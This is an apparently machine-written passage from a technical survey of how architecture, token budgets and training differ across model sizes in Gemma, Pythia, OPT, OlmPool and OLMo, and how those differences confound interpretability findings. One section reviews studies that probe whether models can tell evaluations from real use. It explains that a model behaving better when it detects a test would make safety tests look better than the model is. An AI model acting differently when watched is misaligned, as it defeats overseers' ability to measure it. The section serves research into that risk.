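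The 1B and 4B models differ in several ways. The three models larger than 1B use a vision encoder, a separate network that turns each image into 256 vectors. Their token budgets include images, so the 4B model didn't necessarily train on twice as much text as the 1B.

The difference in context length is also more serious here than in Qwen3, where it comes from a setting applied at inference. Google trained all the Gemma 3 models in the report on sequences of 32K tokens, then extended the three larger ones to 128K at the end of pretraining and rescaled their rotary position encoding by a factor of 8. The change affects the global attention layers, one in every six, which can attend to the whole context. The other layers are local and attend only to the last 1,024 tokens. A long-range attention head that appears at 4B but not at 1B could result from this extension.

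In Google's memorization results, the 4B, 12B and 27B models reproduced training text at nearly the same rate, and the 1B model did so less. Memorization may rise with size and then level off, but the only clear change is between the 1B and 4B models, which also differ in input type, context length and token budget, so size may not be the cause.

Distillation may also have affected some sizes more than others. Google doesn't name the pretraining teacher. In a test with one student and two teachers, the smaller teacher gave better results in short training runs and the larger one in long runs. Lu and Liu's finding that stronger teachers can help less came from runs of 50 billion tokens, so it may not apply to models trained on trillions.

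### Gemma 4: which model is bigger?

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five models. The table adds details from the company's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*. MMLU Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam.

| | E2B | E4B | 12B | 26B-A4B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 5.1B | 8B | 12.0B | 25.2B | 30.7B |
| Effective or active parameters | 2.3B | 4.5B | 12.0B | 3.8B | 30.7B |
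| Layers | 35 | 42 | 48 | 30 | 60 |
| Local layers per global layer | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reach of local layers, in tokens | 512 | 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Per-layer embeddings | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Layers that reuse earlier keys and values | 20 | 18 | none | none | none |
| Keys also serve as values in global layers | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Audio in training data | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
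| MMLU Pro score | 60.0 | 69.4 | 77.2 | 82.6 | 85.2 |

The 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only 3.8 billion parameters for each token. It is the second-largest model by total parameters and the second-smallest by active or effective parameters, and it has the fewest layers. MMLU Pro scores rise smoothly with total parameters, but in order of active or effective parameters they run 60.0, 82.6 (the 26B-A4B), 69.4, 77.2 and 85.2. Total parameters seem the better measure of size for an exam that depends partly on stored facts, but they aren't necessarily better for studying how much computation a model does on each token.

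E2B and E4B store extra embeddings for every layer. Their "effective" parameter count, which is different from an "active" count, leaves these out because the model only looks them up. Using total or effective parameters changes the slope of a trend even when it doesn't change the order of the models. Between E2B and E4B, the MMLU Pro score rises by 14.5 points per doubling of total parameters, or 9.7 points per doubling of effective parameters.

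### How the different parts could change a measurement

In most transformers, a token's embedding enters the residual stream once, before the first layer. With per-layer embeddings, each layer looks up another small vector for the token. Leaving out how the layer transforms that vector before adding it, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell) + P_\ell(t),$$

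where $t$ is the token at that position. The parameter counts imply 256 numbers per token in each layer.

This complicates patching. Suppose a researcher copies the residual stream at "Paris" into a text that has "Rome" in the same place. In the 12B model, the later layers at that position start from the copied stream alone. In E2B, every later layer also looks up its own vector for "Rome", because that is still the token in the text. The patch could have a weaker effect in E2B even if both models used the same mechanism.

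E2B and E4B also share keys and values between layers. Later layers reuse the keys and values of earlier ones but compute their own queries (Raschka, *KV Sharing*). The scheme comes from Gemma 3n, an earlier family in which all the top layers use keys and values from the middle of the network (Google, *Introducing Gemma 3n*). If Gemma 4 works the same way, E2B's last 20 layers get information about other tokens only from keys and values computed at about layer 15, so what the model computes at one position in those last layers can't reach any later position in the text.

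The cutoff would come at 43% of the depth in E2B and 57% in E4B, and the larger models have none. A study of where information stops moving between tokens might then report that it stops later in larger models, even though the difference comes from a memory-saving technique. Sharing also complicates ablation. The last 20 layers of E2B should include 16 local ones, so zeroing one shared local value head could affect 17 layers at once.

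The larger models save memory differently, by using keys as values in their global layers:

$$O_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_iK_{g(i)}^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)K_{g(i)}.$$

Position encoding rotates only a quarter of each key, so the model can store one full vector plus the rotated quarter, or 1.25 vectors instead of 2. This matches the 37.5% saving that Google reports. Researchers often study where a head attends, which depends on its keys, separately from what it copies, which depends on its values. In these global layers the same matrix produces both keys and values, so changing that matrix can't isolate either behavior.

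The 12B and 31B models are the best pair to compare. Google's *Gemma 4 12B* describes them as having the same decoder structure. But the 12B takes in raw image patches and audio directly, while the 31B uses a separate vision encoder and was not trained on audio. Google gives no token budget for any Gemma 4 model.

With reasoning switched off, the chat versions of the three larger models still write an empty thought block before the answer, while those of E2B and E4B don't. A probe on the first generated token would therefore read a formatting marker in the larger models and the start of the answer in E2B and E4B.

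### A probe that seems to improve with size

If a model behaves better when it detects a test, safety tests will make it look safer than it is. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, asked whether larger models distinguish tests from real use more clearly. They report results for 15 models from 0.27B to 70B but name only ten in the four families they kept. Five of the ten are Gemma 3 models, and the others come from Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and GPT-OSS.

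Their probe started from 203 contrasting prompts, such as a question about whether the model knows it is undergoing an evaluation, with "Yes" and "No" as options. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for deployment (real use) from the average for testing and scaled the result to length one. They then measured how well this direction separated 400 other prompts, half from tests and half from real use:

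$$\mathbf{v}_\ell = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{a}}_\ell^{\text{test}}-\bar{\mathbf{a}}_\ell^{\text{real}}}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf{a}}_\ell^{\text{test}}-\bar{\mathbf{a}}_\ell^{\text{real}}\rVert}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_\ell\,\lvert \mathrm{AUROC}_\ell-0.5\rvert.$$

AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a test prompt above a real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The reported score is from the best layer, and a probe that ranks the prompts backwards scores as high as one that ranks them correctly.

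Chaudhary and colleagues drew a smoothed trend line through the scores and described the rise as a power law that could forecast the awareness of future models. They didn't give an exponent. The score can't exceed 0.5, so no rising power law can hold indefinitely. A later reanalysis, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026), puts the correlation with size at 0.600, so size accounts for about 36% of the variation.

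Family and size are also hard to separate in this sample. Among the ten named models, every one below 3B is a text-only Gemma 3, and the largest is Llama 3.1 70B. Part of the rise could reflect the move from text-only Gemmas to other designs. It is also unclear what size to assign GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses under 4 billion parameters for each token.

The researchers left Qwen2.5 out of the main analysis because its small models scored unusually high and its probes peaked in unusual layers. They attributed this to contamination, meaning the models may have trained on test questions. But they had no direct evidence of contamination for these prompts, and dropping a family that doesn't fit makes agreement among the rest less informative. They kept Gemma 3 27B, whose probes peaked at layer 3, although they noted its resemblance to Qwen2.5-32B, whose probes peaked at layer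 2.

### A different trend in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied nearly the same probe to 11 models, including Qwen. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from real use.

| | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
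| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.711 | 33% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.791 | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.792 | 97% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 56% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.754 | 2% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.730 | 3% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 88% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 98% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 38% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 43% | 52% |

Manek concludes that evaluation awareness doesn't follow one power law, because the score falls with size in Gemma 2 and goes up and down in Qwen2.5. Manek also concludes that the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones.

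In Gemma 2, the probe's score already drops from 2B to 9B, both of which were distilled, so the 27B model's different training doesn't explain the whole fall. The best layer moves slightly later from 2B to 9B and moves earlier only at 27B, where the training and architecture also change. The probe is also close to chance at 27B, so its best layer there may mean little.

In Qwen2.5, the peak moves earlier between 3B and 7B, which is also where the models switch from tied to separate embeddings. The switch could contribute to the shift, though the tied 0.5B model doesn't fit the pattern. The two Llama models peak at similar depths, perhaps only because they share an 8B parent.

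The very early peak at 14B has a more basic problem. Manek counts layers from one and reads the stream before each layer's attention. A depth of 0.021 in a 48-layer model is layer 1, where the stream contains only token embeddings. Manek took the probe's direction from the answer letter at the end of each prompt, and Noël describes the prompt pairs as the same questions with the letter swapped. If the test-like answer is A in a share $p$ of the pairs and B in the rest, the direction at layer 1 is

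$$\big(p\,\mathbf{e}_A+(1-p)\,\mathbf{e}_B\big)-\big((1-p)\,\mathbf{e}_A+p\,\mathbf{e}_B\big)=(2p-1)(\mathbf{e}_A-\mathbf{e}_B),$$

where $\mathbf{e}_A$ and $\mathbf{e}_B$ are the embeddings of the two letters.

So at 14B, the best "evaluation" direction is probably just the difference between the letters A and B. It can still separate the two groups of prompts, because the test prompts are multiple-choice questions and the others are ordinary requests. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction early, as a property of the whole prompt. That can't explain a peak at layer 1, because no attention layer has combined information from different tokens by that point.

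### Changing the prompt reverses the trend

Noël tested how much the result depends on the wording used to build the probe. He wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of real use, made all 36 possible pairs, and placed each pair around identical tasks. The table gives the scores for three pairs, measured as distance from 0.5, as in Chaudhary and colleagues. All three use the same words to describe the evaluation as a monitored trial, and differ only in how they describe real use.

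| Description of real use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Every comparison uses the same four Qwen2.5 models, so differences in architecture or training can't explain the change of direction. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Four models is a small sample, but the slopes were not just noise from the choice of test prompts. When Noël split those prompts in half, the slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776. Trends in both directions also appeared in six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2.

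This weakens the case for excluding Qwen. The small Qwen2.5 models outscored the large ones under 18 of the 36 pairs, so the pattern that Chaudhary and colleagues linked to contamination appears under only half the wordings. Contamination should have a more consistent effect, because a model would have seen the same questions whichever wording a researcher used. Manek also checked whether the 11 models had memorized the test prompts and found no sign that any had.

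Noël also tested whether the probes detect anything specific to evaluation. He kept Manek's prompts but randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as the test. The resulting directions should carry no information about evaluation, yet they reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores for the four smallest Qwen2.5 models. A classifier that only counted words separated the 400 test prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" indicated a test, and words such as "write" indicated a real request.

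Resampling the prompts typically moved the best layer across 26% of the network, and in one case 83%. The depth shift Manek reports may exist, but a single best layer is too unstable to establish it.

Noël is too generous in concluding that the trend found by Chaudhary and colleagues survives. The evidence is that correcting for the advantage of choosing the best of many layers only lowers the correlation from 0.600 to 0.561. This rules out one explanation, but Noël did not vary the wording or run the random-swap test on Chaudhary and colleagues' models, and those were the checks that weakened results most elsewhere.

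### What the families can and can't settle

Chaudhary and colleagues studied Gemma 3 and Manek studied Gemma 2, so their opposite trends don't necessarily contradict each other. Larger models were trained on more tokens in both Gemma 2 and, from 1B upward, Gemma 3, so neither parameter count nor the amount of training text can alone explain why one trend rises and the other falls. Two other differences might contribute. Gemma 2 27B was pretrained without a teacher model, and the smallest Gemma 3 models are text-only. But changing the wording can reverse the trend even in the same models, so it is too early to attribute the disagreement to any of these differences.

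Agreement between families is similarly limited as evidence, because if every study uses multiple-choice questions as tests and chat requests as real use, a probe that detects only format could score higher with size in every family. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates format from purpose with four groups of prompts, including real user requests rewritten as benchmark questions and conversational prompts used as tests.

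Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used these prompts in a larger study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, which asked models to judge whether a text came from a test. On ordinary transcripts, 24 of 37 models beat chance, and AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. When format no longer revealed the answer, AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and from 0.644 to 0.491 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so nearly all of their apparent awareness was sensitivity to format.

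Post-training had a larger effect than size. Instruction tuning raised Gemma 2 9B's AUROC on the transcripts by 0.17, more than the 0.14 that the size trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in parameters. The effect of post-training matters most in families such as Qwen3, where post-training differs between sizes.

Models may still distinguish tests from real use internally. In a separate experiment, Nayan and colleagues' probes scored above 0.98 even on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own answers below chance, and changing activations along such directions affected behavior on three other tasks. But this part of the study focused on Gemma 3 1B and 4B, which fall on either side of the family's main break, and scores that close to 1 leave little room for a trend with size. The 4B, 12B and 27B models would make a fairer comparison, because all three take images, have the same context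 length and learned from a teacher model. The probes would need many wordings and prompts whose format doesn't reveal the answer, and the models' training token budgets would still differ.

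## Research suites trained under one recipe, and what they still leave uneven

Researchers have trained a few suites of models to hold the recipe fixed across sizes. The best known is Pythia, from the nonprofit group EleutherAI. Biderman and colleagues trained eight sizes, from 70M to 12B parameters, on the same text in the same order, using a public English collection called the Pile. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens, over 143,000 steps of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

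The group saved each model 154 times: once before training, ten times during the first 512 steps, and then every 1,000 steps. It also released a program that reconstructs the exact text used at each training step. The group trained a second set of eight models on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed.

Biderman and colleagues kept the design the same even where they expected it to hurt the small models. Every size has separate input and output embeddings, because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability easier. Every size also runs attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel, so that both read the same stream:

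$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

In Llama, the input to the feed-forward sublayer includes the output of attention in the same layer. In Pythia it doesn't, so a mechanism that needs attention followed by the feed-forward sublayer takes at least two layers.

Even this group's preliminary release used training settings that differed between sizes. The 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches twice as large as the others, and the learning rate of the two largest models fell to zero by the end of training instead of to a tenth of its peak. The group retrained every model to remove both differences. Training one full set takes about 136,000 GPU hours, so training two sets twice took about 544,000.

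### Where Pythia is irregular

The table combines the published design of each size with some simple arithmetic.

| | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Dimensions per head | Heads in the whole model | Peak learning rate | Tokens per parameter outside the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 | 48 | 0.0010 | 15,900 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 144 | 0.0006 | 3,500 |
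| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 384 | 0.0003 | 990 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 128 | 0.0003 | 370 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 384 | 0.0002 | 250 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 1,024 | 0.00016 | 120 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 | 0.00012 | 47 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 | 1,440 | 0.00012 | 26 |

The 1B model has an unusual shape, with fewer layers than the 410M, fewer heads than the 160M, and heads four times as wide as those in either. Switching off one head removes 1/8 of a layer's attention at 1B but 1/32 at 2.8B, so a study that ablates single heads could find they matter less in the larger model for that reason alone.

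The 410M and 1.4B models are unusually well matched, with the same number of layers and heads, and so are the 2.8B and 6.9B models. Within each pair, head counts and layer positions are directly comparable, and the main differences are width and learning rate.

The last column shows the same trade-off as in Qwen3. Training every size on the same amount of text gives the small models far more tokens per parameter. If all parameters are counted, 300 billion tokens is about 4,300 per parameter at 70M and 25 at 12B.

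Training on the same text makes the suite's models easier to compare, but differences in ability still complicate the comparison. In one of the suite's first results, Biderman and colleagues compared multiplication accuracy on numbers that are common in the training text with accuracy on rare ones. With four worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was higher on the most common tenth of numbers than on the rarest tenth by 9 points at 160M, 13 at 1B, 66 at 2.8B and 76 at 12B. Each number appeared equally often in every model's training, so exposure can't explain why the gap grows with size. But the small models could hardly multiply at all, which left little room for a gap between common and rare numbers.

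### Do circuits stay the same across sizes?

Tigges and colleagues used Pythia to ask whether circuits hold up over training and across scale. They chose four tasks that small models can learn:

- names, as in the example of John and Mary;
- pronouns, where "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should continue with "he";
- years, where "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 32;
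- agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are".

"LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale" tested behavior at every Pythia size and searched for circuits in the models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. The models learned each task after a similar number of tokens, whatever their size. Most formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion.

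The researchers worked out the full algorithm only for the name task. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred, a second group uses this to direct attention away from "John", and a third group copies "Mary" to the output while others suppress the repeated name. To check each step, the researchers measured how much of the effect passed through the expected heads. In every size from 160M to 2.8B, the share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. The 160M model lacked one type of head that the larger models used to detect duplicate tokens.

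This is good evidence that one algorithm recurs over a wide range of sizes, but the algorithm comparison covers only one task, so the evidence is narrower than the paper's title, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, suggests. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more than one solution, may show different trends.

Individual heads were less stable than the algorithm. In the 160M model, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, another head stopped helping to continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", just as a head in the last layer took over. Performance on the tasks hardly changed. If two model sizes use different heads for the same task, that difference may therefore be no more meaningful than a difference between two points in one training run.

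Pythia's irregular shape matters most for the finding that larger models have larger circuits. The number of components in a circuit correlated with model size at 0.72 for names and agreement, 0.90 for years and 0.60 for pronouns. But the total number of heads and feed-forward layers in the six models from 70M to 2.8B also correlates with model size at 0.90. A circuit that always used the same fraction of these components would therefore match the highest correlation found. Comparing the 410M and 1.4B models would be more informative, because both have 384 heads and 24 feed-forward layers.

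The learning rate may also explain why the 6.9B and 12B models learned the names task at about the pace of the 160M model, more slowly than the sizes in between. Tigges and colleagues suggest that there may be a ceiling on how fast the necessary heads can form. But the two largest models also had the lowest learning rates in the suite, which could have slowed them down even without a ceiling.

### Why the batch size had to match

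Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a reason to care about the correction to Pythia's batches. They trained small models with many batch and context sizes, and found that these two settings predict when induction heads start to form. Model size added nothing significant. If $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in each, the number of training tokens needed is about

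$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

This formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values for models from 50M to 7B. With Pythia's settings, it gives about 0.8 billion tokens for the start of the rise, which is roughly consistent with induction heads being fully visible soon after 2 billion. Doubling the batch size multiplies $N$ by $2^{0.63}$, or 1.55. So in the preliminary release, induction heads at 160M, 410M and 1.4B should have needed about 55% more text than at the other sizes, an uneven pattern that could have taken a researcher a long time to explain.

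Trott did find a small effect of size on a related kind of head, the one that attends to the previous token. In Pythia models from 14M to 410M, larger models formed such heads slightly earlier, and their strongest head directed more of its attention to the previous token. However, Trott scored each model by its single best head, and the 410M model has 384 heads while the 70M has 48. The best of 384 would tend to score higher than the best of 48 even if size had no other effect. The learning rate also varies across these models.

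### How much two runs or two searches can differ

The original suite has one run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M, with new initial weights and newly shuffled text. Average accuracy and the general course of training were very similar across runs, but the runs agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

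Two of the ten runs at 410M were outliers, with sudden spikes in the loss and unusual final accuracy. If one of those had been the only 410M model, it could have distorted any trend across model sizes. Nobody has trained models with extra seeds at the sizes from 1B to 12B, so we don't know how often this happens across most of the size range.

In PolyPythias, the uneven tokens per parameter also affected benchmark accuracy, which fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, and fell most in the smallest models. Comparing final checkpoints therefore means comparing small models that are past their peak accuracy with large ones that are still improving.

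The saved checkpoints partly solve this, because a researcher can use earlier checkpoints of the small models. To match the 12B model's 26 tokens per parameter, they would use the 410M model at about 8 billion tokens and the 70M at about 0.5 billion. But induction heads form after 0.5 billion tokens, so the 70M model would seem to lack a mechanism that it learns soon afterwards. The learning rate also would not have decayed by those early checkpoints. Running the comparison both ways is more informative, since a trend that appears under both kinds of matching doesn't depend on which one the researcher chooses.

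The search for a circuit adds its own variation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia sizes between 70M and 1.4B. The task was to copy from an earlier sequence, predicting "D" when "A B C" appears again after "A B C D". They drew the tokens from four bands, ranging from common to rare in the training text, plus a mixed control, and ran the search three times for each model and band.

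Connections found for one band also helped on the others, and in every model above 70M, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The circuits looked specialized because those for rare tokens were larger and different bands gave different connections, but even repeated searches within one band returned different circuits that did the same thing. The researchers also built small models that used separate components for two rules, and the same tests detected the difference, so the method can detect at least some specialization.

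This weakens any claim that two sizes work differently because their circuits contain different parts. Before attributing a difference to size, a researcher needs to know how much two circuits from the same model differ. The researcher also needs to evaluate the circuits from both sizes by the same rule. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the connections the search selected, raised measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

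### OPT-350M, the odd member of an older family

Meta's OPT is an earlier research family of nine sizes, from 125M to 175B. Most of them normalize the residual stream (rescale it to a standard size) before each attention layer reads it, which Hugging Face lists as the default for OPT. The 350M model does not. Hugging Face's *opt-350m / config.json* switches that setting off, so the model normalizes after adding the layer's output:

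$$\text{before: } h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad \text{after: } h' = \mathrm{Norm}(h + \mathrm{Attn}(h)).$$

Normalizing before attention keeps the residual stream a sum, so a researcher can measure one head's contribution directly. With normalization afterwards, every layer rescales the total, including what earlier layers added. By the end, the contribution of a head at layer 3 has been rescaled many times, so the same calculation measures something different.

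The 350M model also stores its embeddings in 512 dimensions and expands them to the 1,024 that its layers use, so applying the logit lens requires projecting down to the narrower space.

Neither difference shows in the model's name or parameter count. Biderman and colleagues list OPT-350M as equivalent in architecture to Pythia-410M, and the two models do have the same width and the same number of layers and heads. If a property of OPT rises smoothly with size except at 350M, the configuration file is the first place to look for an explanation.

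### OlmPool: 26 models of one size

Most of the designs discussed so far changed along with something else. OlmPool deliberately varies the architecture while holding size nearly constant. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens each, with the same text, order, tokenizer and learning-rate schedule. They then trained each model on another 10 billion tokens of long documents so that it could handle a 64K context.

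They varied four choices, and took every option from a recent Llama, Qwen or Olmo model:

- normalization, including whether the model normalizes queries and keys before comparing them (QK norm);
- the number of key-value heads, from 4 to 32 for 32 query heads, so that 32 is MHA and anything lower is GQA;
- sliding windows, where three of every four layers attend only to the last 4,096 tokens;
- the context length in pretraining, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.

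On HELMET, a set of long-context tests that includes finding facts, reranking documents and learning from examples, the models' scores at 32K ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Ordinary measurements predicted these scores poorly. Final pretraining loss explained 29% of the variation, the average of 16 standard short-context benchmarks explained 17%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text, the best single predictor of this kind, explained 39%.

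The choices interact. These five models have no QK norm and were pretrained with the longer context. The two scores in the last cell come from different initial weights.

| | Full attention in every layer | Sliding windows in three of four layers |
|---|---|---|
| MHA | 54.4 | 53.7 |
| GQA with 8 key-value heads | 52.4 | 44.8 and 43.6 |

Moving from MHA to GQA on its own lowers the score by 2 points, and using sliding windows on their own lowers it by 0.7. Adding those losses predicts a score of 51.7 for a model with both, but the two such models scored about 44. One possible reason is that sliding windows leave fewer layers to carry information over long distances, and GQA then reduces the number of keys and values in those layers.

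The number of these four choices in a model explained 67% of the variation in scores, and 61% when Bertsch and colleagues predicted each model's score from the other 25 models. The count predicts scores well even though some choices are more harmful than others. Replacing Olmo 3's normalization with the kind Llama uses raised the score by 6 points, while shorter pretraining context and sliding windows each lowered it by only 1 to 2 points on average.

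Those smaller effects are hard to tell from chance. Four pairs of models in the pool differ only in their initial weights, and their scores at 32K differ by 1.2, 3.6, 3.9 and 4.5 points, so a difference in initial weights could account for a loss of 1 or 2 points. The researchers reduced this problem by reusing initial weights where they could. The combined effects are much larger and appear in several comparisons, so they are less likely to be due to chance.

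The differences also persisted with more training. After 50 billion tokens of long documents, the worst design still scored lower than the Llama 3 design had after 1 billion. Two designs that the researchers followed to 2 trillion pretraining tokens kept their ranking.

### What happens to attention

Bertsch and colleagues then measured the share of the models' attention that goes to the first 100 visible tokens in 100 long documents. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so its attention must still go somewhere when no token is useful. In many models it goes to the first few tokens, which researchers call an attention sink.

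Models with QK norm had weaker sinks, and models with stronger sinks did better on long contexts ($R^2$ = 0.38). This was a surprise, because developers often treat sinks as a defect. A rough calculation shows why QK norm might matter. It rescales queries and keys to a standard length, and for heads of 128 dimensions, before any learned scaling, this caps the attention score at $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$. If one token has that score and $n$ others score zero, the first token receives

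$$\frac{e^{11.3}}{e^{11.3}+n}$$

of the attention. That is 95% with 4,096 other tokens and 71% with 32,768. Without the cap, a model can raise the score further to make up for a longer text. Training can adjust the learned scaling too, so the real limit is softer than this.

Models with QK norm tend to have both weaker sinks and lower long-context scores, so the link between sinks and long-context ability doesn't show that sinks help. QK norm could weaken sinks and separately damage long-context ability. The researchers also report that QK norm lowered the entropy of attention (how widely a head spreads it), whereas an earlier study they cite found that it raised entropy. They also looked for heads specialized in retrieving facts from the context and found little difference between the models, possibly because the models were too weak.

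Timing also complicates comparisons. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed three models of about 1B active parameters through training. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads acting as sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion tokens, long after induction heads had formed. In Pythia 1B, it rose gradually. OlmPool's main comparison comes after 140 billion tokens of pretraining, so some models with weak sinks might have developed stronger ones with more training.

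### What OlmPool means for size ladders

If a company changes two small design choices between its 8B and 70B models, neither the company nor a researcher correcting for the changes can assume that their effects are additive. In the table above, the loss from sliding windows was 0.7 points in one setting and about 8 in another. A correction measured on one model may be badly wrong for another that also differs in a second choice.

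OlmPool also reports that models with nearly the same short-context scores ended up with very different attention patterns and long-context ability. Researchers may take similar loss or benchmark scores as a sign that a design difference hardly matters, but ordinary benchmarks are a poor test of whether two architectures are interchangeable for an interpretability study of retrieval or long-range copying.

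OlmPool has only one model size, so it can't show whether these effects grow, shrink or disappear in larger models. It also didn't map circuits. But its models could be used to test the claim in *Architecture, Not Scale* that GQA concentrates circuits, because some use MHA, others use GQA, and all have 38 released checkpoints. The test would need some care, since the researchers widened the feed-forward layers of most GQA models to keep the total size similar, as Meta did in Llama 2.

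### Newer suites with several sizes

OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, is the most realistic of the open families. OLMo 2 has four sizes from 1B to 32B, and it made possible the controlled distillation experiments on 1B students described earlier. It is less uniform across sizes than Pythia, however. As in Llama 2, the largest model uses a different kind of attention. The configuration files give the 7B and 13B models MHA but the 32B model GQA, with five query heads per key-value head. The token budget also rises, from about 4 trillion at 7B to about 6 trillion at 32B. Olmo 3 comes in only two sizes, 7B and 32B, which is enough to make a comparison but not to show the shape of a trend.

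OLMo's checkpoints also start too late for some questions. Xu lists the first checkpoint at 2 million tokens for Pythia 1B, 2 billion for OLMo 1B and 20 billion for OLMoE, a related mixture-of-experts model. Xu dates OLMoE's induction heads to 20 billion tokens, but they may have formed much earlier, since that is the first checkpoint available.

Comparing two suites doesn't isolate one factor either. Xu uses Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B to test the effect of training text at a fixed scale, but OLMo 1B also has twice as many heads per layer and was trained on ten times as many tokens. The text is therefore only one of several possible reasons that its sinks formed so differently.

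Other projects train smaller models on a more regular grid. The open-sci-ref models run from 0.13B to 1.7B parameters and repeat the same designs on several public datasets, so a researcher can check whether a trend across sizes depends on the training data. The 255 models in *Relative Scaling Laws* are matched on total training compute, which is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. At a fixed budget, doubling the parameters halves the tokens, so tokens per parameter fall to a quarter. Within one budget, tokens per parameter therefore vary more with size than they do in Pythia. But the suite covers many sizes at several budgets, so a researcher can choose models that match in tokens per parameter, or nearly match in total tokens, without using intermediate checkpoints.

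### Control or realism

Pythia differs from the models people deploy. Its largest model has 12B parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Qwen3-0.6B was trained on 36 trillion. Pythia has no GQA, long context or post-training, and its layers are parallel, unlike Llama's. A mechanism that depends on any of these features will be missing or different in Pythia, however carefully the researcher controls the comparison.

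How much this matters depends on the behavior being studied. Copying, grammatical agreement and recalling common facts are basic to predicting text, so a result about them in Pythia has a fair chance of carrying over to other models. But a base model trained on 300 billion tokens may not show evaluation awareness, or give in to a user who objects, at all. If it doesn't, researchers have to study these behaviors in a commercial family, despite its unevenness.

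The gap remains because filling it is expensive. OlmPool took about 170,000 GPU hours, even though it covers only one size and uses a small fraction of a normal token budget. Biderman and colleagues estimated that training their suite with 25 random seeds would cost about $10 million. A suite with sizes up to 70B, modern token budgets and several seeds would cost far more, and companies that could afford it would usually rather spend the money on a better model.

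The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so they are useful together. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark's probes improved with size in both Llama 2 and Pythia, so neither Llama 2's change in attention mechanism nor Pythia's small token budget can explain the whole trend. If the probes had improved only in Llama 2, the Pythia result would not have refuted the trend, since Pythia stops at 12B and the effect might need a larger or better-trained model.

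## How to draw a conclusion about scale from an uneven family

A measured property of a model, such as probe accuracy or circuit size, depends on the model's size and on its other attributes, including design, training objective, data and lineage. A researcher studying one commercial family can only measure the combinations of size and other attributes that the company released.

In the simplest case, the effects add up:

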